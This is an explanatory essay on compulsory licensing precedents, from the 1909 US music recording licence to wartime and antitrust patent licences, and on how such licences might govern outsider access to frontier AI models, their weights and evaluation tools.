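# Compulsory licensing precedents for mandated access to frontier AI models and data

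## What a compulsory licence is and what access to an AI model means

A compulsory licence is legal permission to use something protected, such as an invention, a song or a body of data, without the owner's consent and usually in return for payment. *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions* (Thomas, 2014), a report for the US Congress, applies the term to every kind of intellectual property. In copyright, a statute often grants the licence to anyone who meets its terms, as with the American music licence of 1909. In patent law, an agency or court usually grants licences one at a time. TRIPS, the main world trade treaty on intellectual property, sets the basic rules for these patent licences in *Article 31* (reproduced by the legal archive IPPT). Each authorisation must be judged on its own merits, and the would-be user must first have tried to get a voluntary licence on reasonable commercial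 terms. A state may waive the negotiation requirement in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.

Many countries have such laws for patents, but WIPO (2023), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, noted that firms rarely apply for these licences and authorities rarely grant them. The laws still have an effect, because an owner who knows that a licence is available has a reason to settle first.

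A few companies now develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, and outsiders want to examine and use them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that developers decide who gets access case by case, with no shared standard. Whether a compulsory licence could govern access instead depends on what the licence contains and what "access" to a model means.

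### The five parts of a licence

Any compulsory licence can be described by what triggers it, what it covers, who may use it and for what, what they pay, and who administers it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which lets the European Commission license patents in a crisis, sets out all five.

1. Trigger: the EU must have declared a crisis or emergency under one of a fixed list of laws. The Commission must also conclude that Europe cannot get some indispensable product without the invention, and that nothing milder, such as a voluntary deal, would work in reasonable time. The patent holder has a right to comment beforehand.
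2. Coverage: the licence extends to patents, published patent applications and two related rights. It sets a maximum quantity, excludes exports and lapses when the crisis ends.
3. Users and uses: the Commission names a licensee that can start work quickly. The licensee may make or sell only what European supply requires, and must label the goods and keep records.
4. Payment: the licensee owes the patent holder "adequate remuneration". The Commission sets the sum by looking at the economic value of the licensed activity and at circumstances such as public money spent on developing the invention.
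5. Administration: the Commission runs the scheme with an advisory body whose opinion does not bind it. It can fine a licensee that breaks the terms up to €300,000.

In debates about AI, "licence" often means an official permit that a developer must have before releasing a model. Such a permit restrains the owner, whereas a compulsory licence gives other people access to what the owner holds. The two meanings can be confused. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote a suggestion from the US telecommunications agency NTIA that officials might approve "model licenses" before a developer releases a model for download. Those licences are the developer's own terms for its users, and the official approval works as a permit.

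Governments can also cut off access. According to RUSI, on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut out all its customers to comply. The order was an export control, nearly the opposite of a compulsory licence, because it stopped the owner from supplying people it was willing to serve.

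### What the owner loses and what everyone else gains

Exclusive rights reward people for making things that others could copy cheaply. The reward comes from being able to charge more than a copy costs, or to refuse access altogether, so some people who would have benefited go without.

Suppose a firm develops a test kit that costs $2 to make. Ten clinics would each pay up to $30 for one kit, and ten poorer clinics would each pay up to $12. If the firm charges everyone $30, it sells ten kits and earns $280 above its manufacturing costs. If it charges $12, it sells twenty and earns $200. So it charges $30, and the ten poorer clinics go without a kit they value at six times what it costs to make. Now suppose the law lets any manufacturer copy the kit for a fixed royalty, and competition pushes the price down to the manufacturing cost plus that royalty.

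| Royalty per kit | Price | Clinics served | Owner's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | $30 | 10 | $280 |
| $5 | $7 | 20 | $100 |
| $10 | $12 | 20 | $200 |
| $15 | $17 | 10 | $150 |

With a royalty of $10, every clinic gets a kit and the owner keeps most of the income, but whether that is the best outcome depends on what the kit cost to develop. If development cost $150, the firm still makes a profit and the licence is a clear gain. If it cost $240, the firm would have developed the kit with a full exclusive right, but not if it had expected the licence, and then no clinic would get a kit. In this example, no royalty would both let all twenty clinics have a kit and cover a development cost of $240.

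Timing makes this harder. Once the kit exists, the development money has been spent, so licensing it nearly always looks attractive. The harm, if any, is that the next kit is never developed, and nobody notices its absence. Whoever sets the royalty will also seldom know the development cost. The firm could avoid the dilemma without a licence by charging poorer clinics less, provided it can stop them from reselling. An AI developer that gives researchers cheap accounts is doing much the same.

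### What there is to have access to

The core of a frontier model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers they control and let outsiders send requests through an API, an interface for software. The model turns the text of each request into successive layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It builds the answer from these probabilities. Ordinary customers see little besides the answer.

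*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels by how far into this process an outsider can reach. With black-box access, the outsider sends requests and sees only what comes back. Grey-box access adds some of the internal values, such as activations or the probabilities used to choose each fragment of text. White-box access exposes all the internals and lets the outsider alter the model by training it further.

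A developer can give others deep access to a model without giving them a copy of the weights. It can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through a special API, an arrangement that researchers call structured access.

Much of what an outsider might want is not in the released model, including the training data, the results of the developer's own tests, the details of its safeguards, and versions that customers never get. One such version is a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse dangerous requests and so lets an evaluator see what the system can do.

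Any of this access can leak sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that knowledge of the safety filters would help someone get past them. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably contain these risks with measures from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument from analogy, and foreign intelligence services want frontier weights more than most of what accountants' reading rooms have held.

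### Permission and delivery

A patent licence works because the invention is already public. *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) describes the traditional view of a patent as a bargain in which the inventor publishes the invention in exchange for twenty years of exclusivity. A manufacturer with a compulsory licence can therefore read the patent, just as a band with a compulsory licence to record a song can listen to the song. The owner doesn't have to do anything in either case and only loses the right to stop the licensee. Consistent with this, the fines in the European Union's crisis regulation fall on licensees and never on patent holders.

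A compulsory patent licence doesn't work when the published patent leaves out information needed to make the product. Dozens of patents may cover a vaccine or another large-molecule medicine, and Gurgula and McDonagh explain that a rival could read them all and still not know how to combine the inventions into the product. The rest, including manufacturing steps, cell lines and samples, is protected as trade secrets. British law provides for compulsory licences of patents but not of trade secrets, so a company could defeat a licence by withholding them. The European Commission's first proposal for the crisis regulation sought to ease the transfer of necessary information, but the final text imposes no duty to disclose trade secrets.

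A closed AI model is the extreme case, because almost nothing important about it is public and the developer's formal rights in it are limited. According to the American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), by lawyers at Sidley Austin, copyright can cover the code that people write, and patents can cover some technical methods. The weights come from an automatic training process, so they probably lack the human author that copyright requires, and bare numbers are unlikely to qualify for a patent. As of mid-2026, no US court had squarely recognised copyright in weights. Developers rely on contracts and on trade secret law, which protects valuable information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Trade secret law does not stop a rival from reaching the same result independently or by reverse engineering.

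Henderson and Lemley reach a similar view of weights and note the practical consequence that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Secrecy protected the weights of Meta's Llama model until copies spread online without authorisation. The company then sent takedown requests under copyright law, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests.

The law protects what a model produces even less. Rivals can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that this is not theft of the model, since the distiller never gets the weights and works from the kind of answers any account holder could get. In Sokhansanj's view, copyright and patent law hardly apply and a trade secret claim would very likely fail, although using false accounts to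 get around a ban might break the computer misuse statute. If Sokhansanj is right, a compulsory licence for even the shallowest access would need its own rule against training competitors, because the general law wouldn't supply one.

If a legislature declared that any university may study the weights of a named closed model, universities would still have no access. The declaration would lift a legal bar that may not exist, but the developer's servers would stay closed to them. A law on access has to order the developer to act, by opening an account with certain settings, running a researcher's experiment, handing over test results or copying the weights to another machine. Older patent and copyright licences mostly lack this duty to deliver, and adding it changes the other terms. Running a model for outsiders takes computing power and staff time, so the payment has to cover a service as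 well as a right. The law also has to specify which version the developer must provide, at what speed and for how long. Some deliveries can't be reversed. A patent licence can lapse at the end of a crisis and a developer can close an API account, but nobody can reliably call back a copy of the weights.

Delivering weights might also involve people outside the deal, because models memorise some of their training texts. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a 2026 analysis of that problem, explains that if the weights contain a "copy" of a book in copyright law's sense, whoever downloads the model to a new server makes another copy of the book. Permission from the developer, or from a statute that dealt only with the developer, would not settle the claim of the book's author.

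Permission alone would still help in some cases. A researcher with an ordinary account already has black-box access, and the obstacles are the terms of use and the threat of a ban. Henderson and Lemley report that some companies have used their terms to intimidate people who look for flaws. The image-generation company Midjourney warned users whose copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You", while researchers were testing whether models would produce infringing pictures. It dropped the clause after the researchers objected. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, permission is nearly all that a licence could add.

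### Three purposes

RUSI groups those seeking access into governments, independent evaluators and the security specialists who defend computer systems. Grouping them by purpose is more useful for designing a licence, because a government might want the model for any of the purposes below.

Safety research aims at general knowledge, such as whether a method for detecting deception works across models. It tends to need deep access, freedom to publish, and a model version that stays available after the developer releases newer ones, so that others can repeat the experiment.

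An auditor checks one developer's claims about one model, preferably before release. The auditor needs the internal test results behind the claims and enough independence that the developer can't hand over only the favourable ones. Publication matters less, because the findings may go to a regulator. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act already let the AI Office demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf.

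People who seek access for public interest use want to use the model, and may not be interested in how it works. A hospital might want help with diagnosis. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, defenders use a model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. These users need many ordinary answers at an affordable price, so black-box access is generally enough.

The test kit example fits public interest use best. If the hospital is a poorer clinic that can't afford the market price, serving it costs the developer little beyond computing power. If it is a paying customer that wants to pay less, the developer's loss depends on the royalty. Auditors and safety researchers buy few answers and take away no customers unless their findings put customers off. A royalty based on lost sales would therefore be almost nothing for an auditor, but if an auditor let the weights leak, the developer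 could lose the model's entire value.

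## Player pianos and the two-cent music licence, 1908 to 1978

The licence to record music was the first compulsory licence in US federal copyright law, although four states had provided for one in the 1780s on books whose copyright owners supplied too few copies or charged too much. Congress enacted the music licence in 1909 with player pianos in mind and left its price at two cents until 1978. Most of the later arguments were about that price.

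### A lawsuit and a set of contracts

A player piano plays itself from a roll of perforated paper. In the early 1900s the White-Smith Music Publishing Company sued Apollo, which made the pianos and the rolls, over two songs, "Kentucky Babe" and "Little Cotton Dolly". According to Cronin's commentary on the case, the publisher feared for its profits from sheet music. Apollo answered that a roll was not a copy of a song, and the Supreme Court agreed in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). The judges held that a copy had to be a written or printed record that a person could read as music. Justice Holmes accepted the result but thought that anything that mechanically reproduced the sounds ought to count as a copy, if necessary under a new law. The same reasoning left composers with no claim on phonograph records. In *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908), The Talking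 Machine World, a trade paper for record makers, called the ruling very important to them, though it recalled that the trade had taken no interest when the suit began.

The Aeolian Company, a rival of Apollo's, funded the White-Smith litigation. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), a legal historian's blog post, traces Aeolian's practice of paying songwriters back to 1882, when one of its predecessors bought a licence even though no court had ruled that it needed one. In 1902 Aeolian signed contracts with many of the main music publishers. It agreed to pay for a test case, and the publishers agreed that if the courts recognised a right to control piano rolls, they would license that right to Aeolian alone.

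Harry Henn, a Cornell law professor, described these contracts in a 1956 study for the Copyright Office, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). A House committee counted more than 80 publishers. The contracts it read covered all the music a publisher owned or might later acquire, for at least 35 years. A second set of contracts would take effect if Congress created the right instead.

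Aeolian's lawyer, Nathan Burkan, denied that this would produce a monopoly. In a pamphlet he pointed out that Aeolian had not signed up all popular music and that the contracts did not cover sound recordings. Mostly IP History suggests, based on the pamphlet, that Aeolian would still at least have dominated the market for piano rolls. Henn left open whether people had exaggerated the danger.

### A new right with a condition attached

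Congress could leave composers unpaid or give them a right that many had in effect already signed over to one company. At hearings in 1906 John O'Connell, who spoke for rival piano makers, said his clients would accept paying composers if every manufacturer that paid could use the music. Two years later the chairman of the Senate's patents committee asked the interested groups to agree on a bill. Songwriters, piano makers and record makers all accepted a universal royalty. Only the record makers objected to the rate of two cents, as too high for cheap records.

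Henn found that the draft bills set the price in several other ways. One would have charged everyone the lowest rate the owner had agreed with a first licensee. Others set the price at 10 percent of the retail price or 5 percent of the manufacturer's receipts. The final bill fixed a flat fee of two cents, then about 5 percent of the manufacturer's price. The flat fee was simpler to collect than a percentage, but it would not rise with prices.

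O'Connell and the chairman of the American Bar Association's copyright committee also supplied the legal justification. They argued that composers had no recording right before the Act, so Congress took nothing from them by creating one with a condition attached. Congress followed that reasoning by applying the Act only to music published and copyrighted after 1 July 1909.

By the 1920s Burkan was working for ASCAP, the composers' royalty-collecting society, and he attacked the licence as unconstitutional. The Constitution lets Congress give authors an "exclusive Right", and in Burkan's view a compulsory licence was the opposite of one. Henn replied that the right was exclusive until the owner chose to use it. No reported case ever settled the point. Burkan explained that a composer who won might have invalidated the whole Act, including the recording right, and that composers also feared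 a boycott by the record companies. The absence of a ruling is therefore weak evidence that the licence was constitutional. Henn's answer still seems right to me, because too narrow a reading of "exclusive" would forbid Congress from granting anything less than a complete monopoly.

The argument only works for new rights. If a legislature gave AI developers a new legal right in their weights, it could attach a compulsory licence to that right on the same reasoning. Attaching one to trade secrets would be harder because the law already protects them.

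### How the licence worked

Under section 1(e) of the Act, the owner of a song could refuse to let anyone record it. Once the owner had recorded it, or had allowed or knowingly tolerated a recording, anybody could make a "similar use" by paying two cents for each roll or record manufactured. The owner had to notify the Copyright Office that recording had begun, and could not sue over unauthorised recordings without doing so.

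A company that relied on the licence had to send the copyright owner a separate notice for each song by registered mail, and a duplicate to the Copyright Office. The blanket licence that streaming services now use does not require a notice for each song. If the owner asked, the company had to report under oath on the 20th of each month how many copies it had made the month before. The royalty covered only the right to record the tune. Performing the record in public for profit needed separate permission, and a federal court held in 1915 that the lyrics did too.

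If a company failed to pay within 30 days of a written demand, a court could award legal costs and up to three times the royalty on top of what the company owed. A company that skipped the notice risked a similar extra award. These penalties did little against a company with no money. Burkan told Congress that many record makers never meant to pay, or delayed until they went bankrupt. Publishers later spent tens of thousands of dollars a year finding and auditing such companies. An owner under a compulsory licence can't turn away unreliable licensees, and in music the usual harm from this was unpaid royalties.

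### Why two cents became a ceiling

A record company that could always get a licence for two cents had no reason to agree to more. Copyright owners could accept less, and often did to get a song recorded. The copyright lawyer Sidney Wattenberg wrote in a letter printed with Henn's study that he could not recall any owner receiving more than two cents. Under a common private contract, the record company paid 1¼ cents for a song on the cheapest records, rising in steps to the full two cents on expensive ones.

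Private contracts also let companies report quarterly and pay only for copies they sold. Sydney Kaye, another lawyer, thought the industry had stopped using the compulsory licence because it required monthly reports and charged for unsold copies. The licence's terms mattered mainly as the alternative both sides had in mind when they negotiated.

Bert Warner, a small publisher, wanted to use that fact to help owners. He proposed charging ten cents for a recording made without the owner's agreement, expecting negotiated rates to stay far lower. This would have made the licence a penalty default, a legal fallback made deliberately unattractive so that people prefer to reach their own agreement. The 1909 licence had inconvenient paperwork, but its price favoured the record companies.

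It is unclear how far the ceiling held royalties down. Piano rolls with printed lyrics fell outside the licence, and in the 1920s publishers usually asked ten cents or more for them. That suggests two cents was well below what some owners could have got. But Henn also noticed that record companies tended to pay the same rates for songs under state common-law copyright, which the licence did not cover. Publishers may have been able to ask more for lyrics because roll makers badly needed them, as rolls without lyrics were becoming unsaleable. Most songwriters may have needed a record company more than it needed any particular song, in which case the ceiling mattered most for hits.

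### What inflation did to two cents

The official US consumer price index begins in 1913, when it stood at 9.9. By 1978 it had risen to 65.2, so a two-cent royalty that had kept pace with the index since 1913 would have been about 13.2 cents (2 × 65.2 ÷ 9.9).

| Year | Consumer price index (1982–84 = 100) | Value of two cents, in 1913 cents | Royalty needed to match two cents in 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
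| 1913 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 cents |
| 1920 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 cents |
| 1933 | 13.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 cents |
| 1956 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 5.5 cents |
| 1978 | 65.2 | 0.3 | 13.2 cents |

Two cents in 1909 had the buying power of 14 to 15 cents in 1978, based partly on later estimates that prices rose by about a tenth between 1909 and 1913.

As a share of record prices, however, the royalty had not fallen, at least up to the 1950s. Ernest Meyers, a lawyer who defended the licence, calculated that the four-cent royalty on an ordinary two-song record was about 10 percent of the manufacturer's price, or 5 percent per song, the same share that Congress had in mind in 1909. Records had become cheap compared with other goods, and companies sold far more of them. Two cents bought a composer much less than before, but record companies could argue that they still paid the same share of their price.

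The flat rate suited some records badly. Wattenberg objected that a company owed the same two cents for George Gershwin's "Rhapsody in Blue" as for Elvis Presley's "Hound Dog". Morris Schnitzer, who represented independent record makers, worried that the rate was too high for low-priced records. Some sold for 25 cents and held four songs, so the full royalty would have taken eight cents of the retail price. Their makers depended on discounts from publishers, who could give a discount to one company and refuse it to another. Schnitzer wanted the royalty to be a uniform percentage of the retail price.

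The two-cent rate survived because only Congress could change it. Members introduced more than twenty bills on the licence between 1925 and 1947. In January 1931 the House passed one that would have ended the licence for new works, but the Senate never voted on it. When the Copyright Act of 1976 took effect in 1978, the rate rose to 2.75 cents, or roughly half a cent per minute for longer pieces. Adjusted for inflation, 2.75 cents was worth about a fifth as much as two cents in 1913. The Act also set up a tribunal that could revise the rate without a new statute.

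### What people expected abolition to do

The Copyright Office commissioned two studies before it proposed a new law. Study 5, by Henn, covered the history and the legal questions. Study 6, by William Blaisdell, the Office's economist, examined the licence's economic effects and the probable effects of ending it. The Office sent the studies to specialists and people in the music business. Their letters on Henn's study contain two conflicting predictions.

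Supporters of the licence expected that, without it, songwriters would make exclusive deals with record companies. Kaye pointed out that record companies were offered far more songs than the market could support, so most writers would grant exclusive rights to the first company that showed interest. Small companies would lose access to the leading songs, and the public would hear fewer versions of each. Meyers listed the ten most popular songs of one week in July 1956, each of which was on sale in two to twelve versions.

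Opponents of the licence thought that exclusive rights would help small companies. Under the licence, if a small company took a risk on an unknown song and it became a hit, a large one could record it within days with a more famous singer. Herman Finkelstein compared this to letting every Broadway theatre stage "My Fair Lady", which would leave little room for new plays. John Schulman and Irwin Karp noted that seven companies had 85 percent of record sales in 1954, another 25 had about 10 percent, and roughly a thousand smaller ones shared the rest. These figures show that the licence had not prevented concentration, but not that the licence caused it, because the large companies also had the famous performers and the distribution networks.

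Opponents added that antitrust law could now deal with any new Aeolian. Aeolian's own history gives this some support. Mostly IP History reports that about ten years after the 1909 Act, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the company over price-fixing and other practices and ordered it to stop.

The most useful evidence was about other countries and came from Ralph Peer, a music publisher with an interest in the outcome. He wrote that owners in most countries outside the English-speaking world were free to grant exclusive recording licences but no longer did, because they earned more when many companies recorded a song. If Peer was right, both sides were wrong about what would follow abolition. Continental publishers bargained through a joint body, which negotiated with the record industry about every two years and usually obtained 8 percent of the retail price of a two-sided record.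 On an 85-cent American record that would have been 6.8 cents, compared with the four cents that American law allowed. Abolition might therefore have raised royalties without reducing access, but it would also have given a good deal of power to whoever bargained for the publishers.

Some readers did not think the evidence could settle the matter. Benjamin Kaplan would not recommend anything without a fuller investigation of the industry. Ralph Brown favoured abolition almost as an experiment, since Congress could step in again if the market worked badly. The head of the Copyright Office also favoured abolition in the U.S. Copyright Office's *General Revision of the U.S. Copyright Law* (1961). Its recommendations, which the legal archive IP Mall reproduces, would have ended the licence after one more year, to give publishers and record companies time to negotiate new contracts, but Congress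 kept the licence.

Parliament abolished a similar British licence in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, even though its royalty, unlike the frozen two cents, rose with record prices. The Copyright Act of 1911 had let anyone record a piece of music once the owner had allowed a first recording, for a royalty of 5 percent of the retail price, with a minimum of a halfpenny per piece. The government could change the rate after seven years with Parliament's approval, and it raised the rate to 6¼ percent in 1928.

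## Patents licensed by war and by antitrust courts, 1917 to 1975

Patents provide better evidence about compulsory licensing than songs do. Nearly every American song came under the same two-cent rule, so people who argued about abolishing it had little to compare it with. After the First World War and again in antitrust cases, however, the US government opened some patents to other firms and left similar ones alone. Economists have since compared what inventors did in each group, and have made a similar comparison for science books from the Second World War.

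These studies usually compare the change in patenting in fields with compulsory licences to the change in similar fields without them. If patenting rises by ten in the first group and by four in the second, the estimated effect of the licences is six. This works only if patenting would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the licences, so the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

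### German chemistry and American licensees

German firms dominated synthetic organic chemistry before the First World War and held most of the US patents in it. In October 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if that helped the war effort. A week before the armistice of November 1918, Congress amended the Act to confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then granted American firms non-exclusive licences to the patents at below-market royalties. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) traces 727 chemical patents that 326 firms licensed in this way between 1919 and 1926.

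Moser and Voena sorted US organic chemistry patents into the Patent Office's narrow technical subclasses. American firms had taken at least one licence in 336 subclasses, and the other 6,912 formed the comparison group. Tariffs and better scientific training helped American chemists in both groups. But after 1918, the annual number of patents by American inventors rose by about 0.15 more per subclass in the licensed group than in the comparison group. This was an increase of nearly 25 percent relative to the average of 0.62 patents a year per subclass. Across their various tests, Moser and Voena put the effect at about 20 percent.

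The main weakness of this evidence is that American firms chose which patents to license. If they chose fields where patenting was about to grow anyway, the estimates would overstate the effect of licensing. Moser and Voena found that firms had chosen fields where Americans were weak. They also found no rise in the licensed subclasses in patenting by French inventors, who lagged behind the Germans too but could not use the licences. These findings answer most of the objection, though the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. When Moser and Voena counted only each patent's primary subclass, the increase fell to 8 percent and was no longer statistically significant, although the estimated effect of each additional licence still was.

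The extra patents also took a long time to appear. The full effect began with patents granted in 1931, which inventors had applied for around 1929, six to nine years after the government had issued most of the licences. American firms were licensed to make German products but didn't know how. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left could run the machines. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia gave the temperatures and pressures in detail but avoided particulars about the catalysts. In laboratory tests during a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug by following a confiscated patent.

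Licensees seem to have learned mainly by doing the work themselves. Within a subclass, each licence held by Du Pont was associated with about four times as many additional Du Pont patents as a licence held by another firm. Moser and Voena treat this comparison as descriptive, since Du Pont may have chosen licences to suit its own research plans.

### What the German firms did next

The usual objection to compulsory licences is that patent owners may stop inventing if others can use the results. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) tested this with 79,591 chemical patents from the German patent office. It compared research fields where American firms had licensed at least one German-owned patent with fields where they had licensed none.

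| Patents by German inventors, per field and year | 1900–1918 | 1919–1930 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 fields with licensed patents | 10.77 | 16.49 | +5.72 |
| 111 fields without | 5.05 | 5.54 | +0.49 |

The two changes differ by about 5.2 patents a year. Some of that difference reflects fields in which patenting was growing for everyone. After Baten and colleagues controlled for foreigners' German patents in the same fields, 2.97 patents a year remained, an increase of 28 percent over the earlier average.

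Some of the additional patents may have been strategic filings of little value. German renewal fees rose steeply with a patent's age, which gave owners a reason to drop patents of little value. The number of patents that owners kept for at least five years increased by 17 percent, which is probably the better measure of real invention.

The fifty firms whose own patents the Americans had licensed also patented more in the affected fields. The estimated increase is 91 percent up to 1930, but in the middle of that period the largest German chemical companies combined as IG Farben and divided the fields among themselves. Using only data up to 1924, the increase is 35 percent. Baten and colleagues attribute it to competition from Americans, who were now inventing in these fields, and from additional German firms. They argue that the established firms invested more in research to stay ahead. Nearly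 40 percent of the later German patents in these fields came from firms that had never patented in the field before.

This is encouraging evidence for compulsory licensing, but the licences covered only the firms' existing American patents. The firms kept their German patents, and so their exclusive rights at home, and in 1920 they could still patent new inventions in the United States. German patenting there soon recovered. In the classes that Moser and Voena studied, German inventors received 259 US patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. Licences that also covered the firms' home market or later inventions might have had a different effect.

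### Reprinting German science books

During the Second World War the US government also licensed German-owned copyrights. Its Book Republication Program gave American publishers temporary licences to print exact reprints of German science books. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) examines the effect on later research. An earlier version of the paper reported that the books' prices fell by 25 percent.

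The comparison group was Swiss science books, which the programme did not cover. The 2018 version used 334 reprinted books and 1,683 Swiss ones. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, each reprinted book gained about 0.2 more English-language citations a year than the comparison predicted, a 67 percent increase. Citations in other languages served as a second check, because people writing in those languages had less to gain from cheap American reprints.

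The extra citations came mostly from places that had gained access to the books. Biasi and Moser found that lower prices had spread the reprints to more American libraries, including those at poorer institutions. The number of new PhDs also grew faster in areas closer to the books. Mathematics benefited especially, because a mathematician needs little beyond the book, while a chemist with a patent and German machinery still needs more to make use of them.

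Biasi and Moser measured the effect on readers. The German authors had already written their books, so the increase in citations can't show whether a permanent licence would have led them to write fewer.

### The Bell patents

The antitrust cases involve the patent owner's home market. In the 1950s the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. Its operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, a subsidiary that made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Another subsidiary, Bell Labs, did the research.

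In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against a break-up. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court makes binding. AT&T kept Western Electric, but the Bell System had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents free of charge, and later ones for a reasonable royalty. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents then in force.

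In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how much other companies built on these inventions by counting patent citations, which are required even when the earlier patent is free to use. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 others from the same year and technical class that had been cited equally often by 1949. They estimated that other companies would have cited each Bell patent an average of 0.115 times a year between 1955 and 1960 without the decree, and that the decree added 0.02, an increase of 17 percent. This amounts to nearly a thousand additional citations across all the free patents.

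Small newcomers gained the most from the decree. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the net sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in exchange, but start-ups had few to offer. After the decree, citations of Bell's work rose by 32 percent among young companies and individual inventors with few patents, compared with about 6 percent among everyone else. These newcomers made a third of all the citations but accounted for about 70 percent of the increase.

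Two checks support the view that the decree caused the rise. First, General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had patent agreements with Bell, so the decree gave them nothing new, and their citations of Bell's patents did not increase. Second, the whole increase came from people with no connection to Bell. Citations by former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell, so the rise was not due to the famous researchers who left the company in those years, such as William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor.

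The size of the effect is less certain. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, an earlier draft of the study, estimated a 7 percent increase in citations. Both versions attribute the increase to young and small firms.

### Why telephone equipment did not benefit

The government had brought the case to open the market for telephone equipment. Yet nearly all the additional citations came from other industries, such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. Many of Bell's patents were useful to them because Bell Labs did basic science and had worked on military projects during the war. Some 58 percent of the free patents had their main use outside telecommunications.

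A newcomer could now build a telephone with Bell's inventions but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Bell's operating companies were the main customers, and they bought from Western Electric. They also refused to connect telephones that other firms had made. A witness told Congress that it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product. The instrument makers did not have this problem, because Bell did not control their customers and the decree barred it from competing with them.

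Bell's own telephone patents continued to grow in number, so Watzinger and colleagues saw no sign of another possible explanation, that telephone technology had run out of promising ideas. Their explanation also fits what happened later. New firms trying to enter the business in the 1960s and 1970s complained that Bell was still shutting them out, and the government sued again in 1974. The break-up of the Bell System in the 1980s finally opened the equipment market.

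Bell's total patenting fell slightly behind the trend at other companies in the same fields. Bell built on its earlier patents a little less than before, but other companies' additional work on them more than made up for that. It also moved its research towards telephones, the only business it had left. This mild response is weak evidence of how other patent owners would react, because Bell was a regulated monopoly that could recover the cost of research from telephone customers and could still charge royalties on new patents. A company that pays for research out of competitive sales might have cut back further.

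Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, doubts that the decree changed much, arguing that it only formalised what AT&T was already doing. AT&T bought electrical technology of every kind and benefited when its suppliers improved on Bell's inventions, so it had good reason to spread those inventions. In 1952, for example, 35 firms paid $25,000 each to attend a Bell symposium on the transistor.

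Langlois is persuasive about the transistor, but the 17 percent estimate comes from patents that Bell obtained before 1949, earlier than the main transistor patents. If the decree had changed nothing, it would also be hard to explain why newcomers began to cite those older patents more while companies with existing agreements did not. Many newcomers probably could not afford $25,000 for a symposium.

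### Xerox, and research budgets under other decrees

Xerox's licensees, unlike most of Bell's, competed directly with the patent owner. In 1975 Xerox settled a Federal Trade Commission case by agreeing to license its copier patents to competitors for small royalties. Offices could buy a rival's copier without asking Xerox, and over the following years Japanese manufacturers took much of the market for small machines. It is unclear how much the decree contributed, because IBM had been selling copiers since 1970, Kodak entered in 1975, and some of the Japanese firms had developed their own designs. The episode shows that licensees can enter an owner's main market when the owner doesn't control the customers, but it doesn't provide a measure of the effect on invention.

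*The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (1977), by the economist F. M. Scherer, compared the research spending of several hundred American corporations, including several dozen under licensing decrees. Those under decrees spent at least as large a share of their sales on research as the others, and if anything a larger one. However, antitrust authorities tend to pursue companies that dominate a technology, and such companies often spend heavily on research anyway. The result therefore makes it unlikely that the decrees caused research to collapse, but they could have caused a moderate cut that the comparison did not detect.

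*Patents and the Corporation*, an earlier study by Scherer and colleagues at Harvard, found instead that companies under decrees tended to patent less, apparently because they kept more of their inventions secret. If so, compulsory patent licensing can reduce what others learn from companies' research even when research spending doesn't change.

### What the owners could foresee

None of these owners had clear warning of the licence when they did most of the work. The cases differed much more in where the licensees sold their products.

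| Licence | What the owner could foresee | Where licensees sold |
|---|---|---|
| German chemical patents | Little before 1917 | In the US, but not in the owners' home market |
| German science books | Perhaps something, after the first war | In the US |
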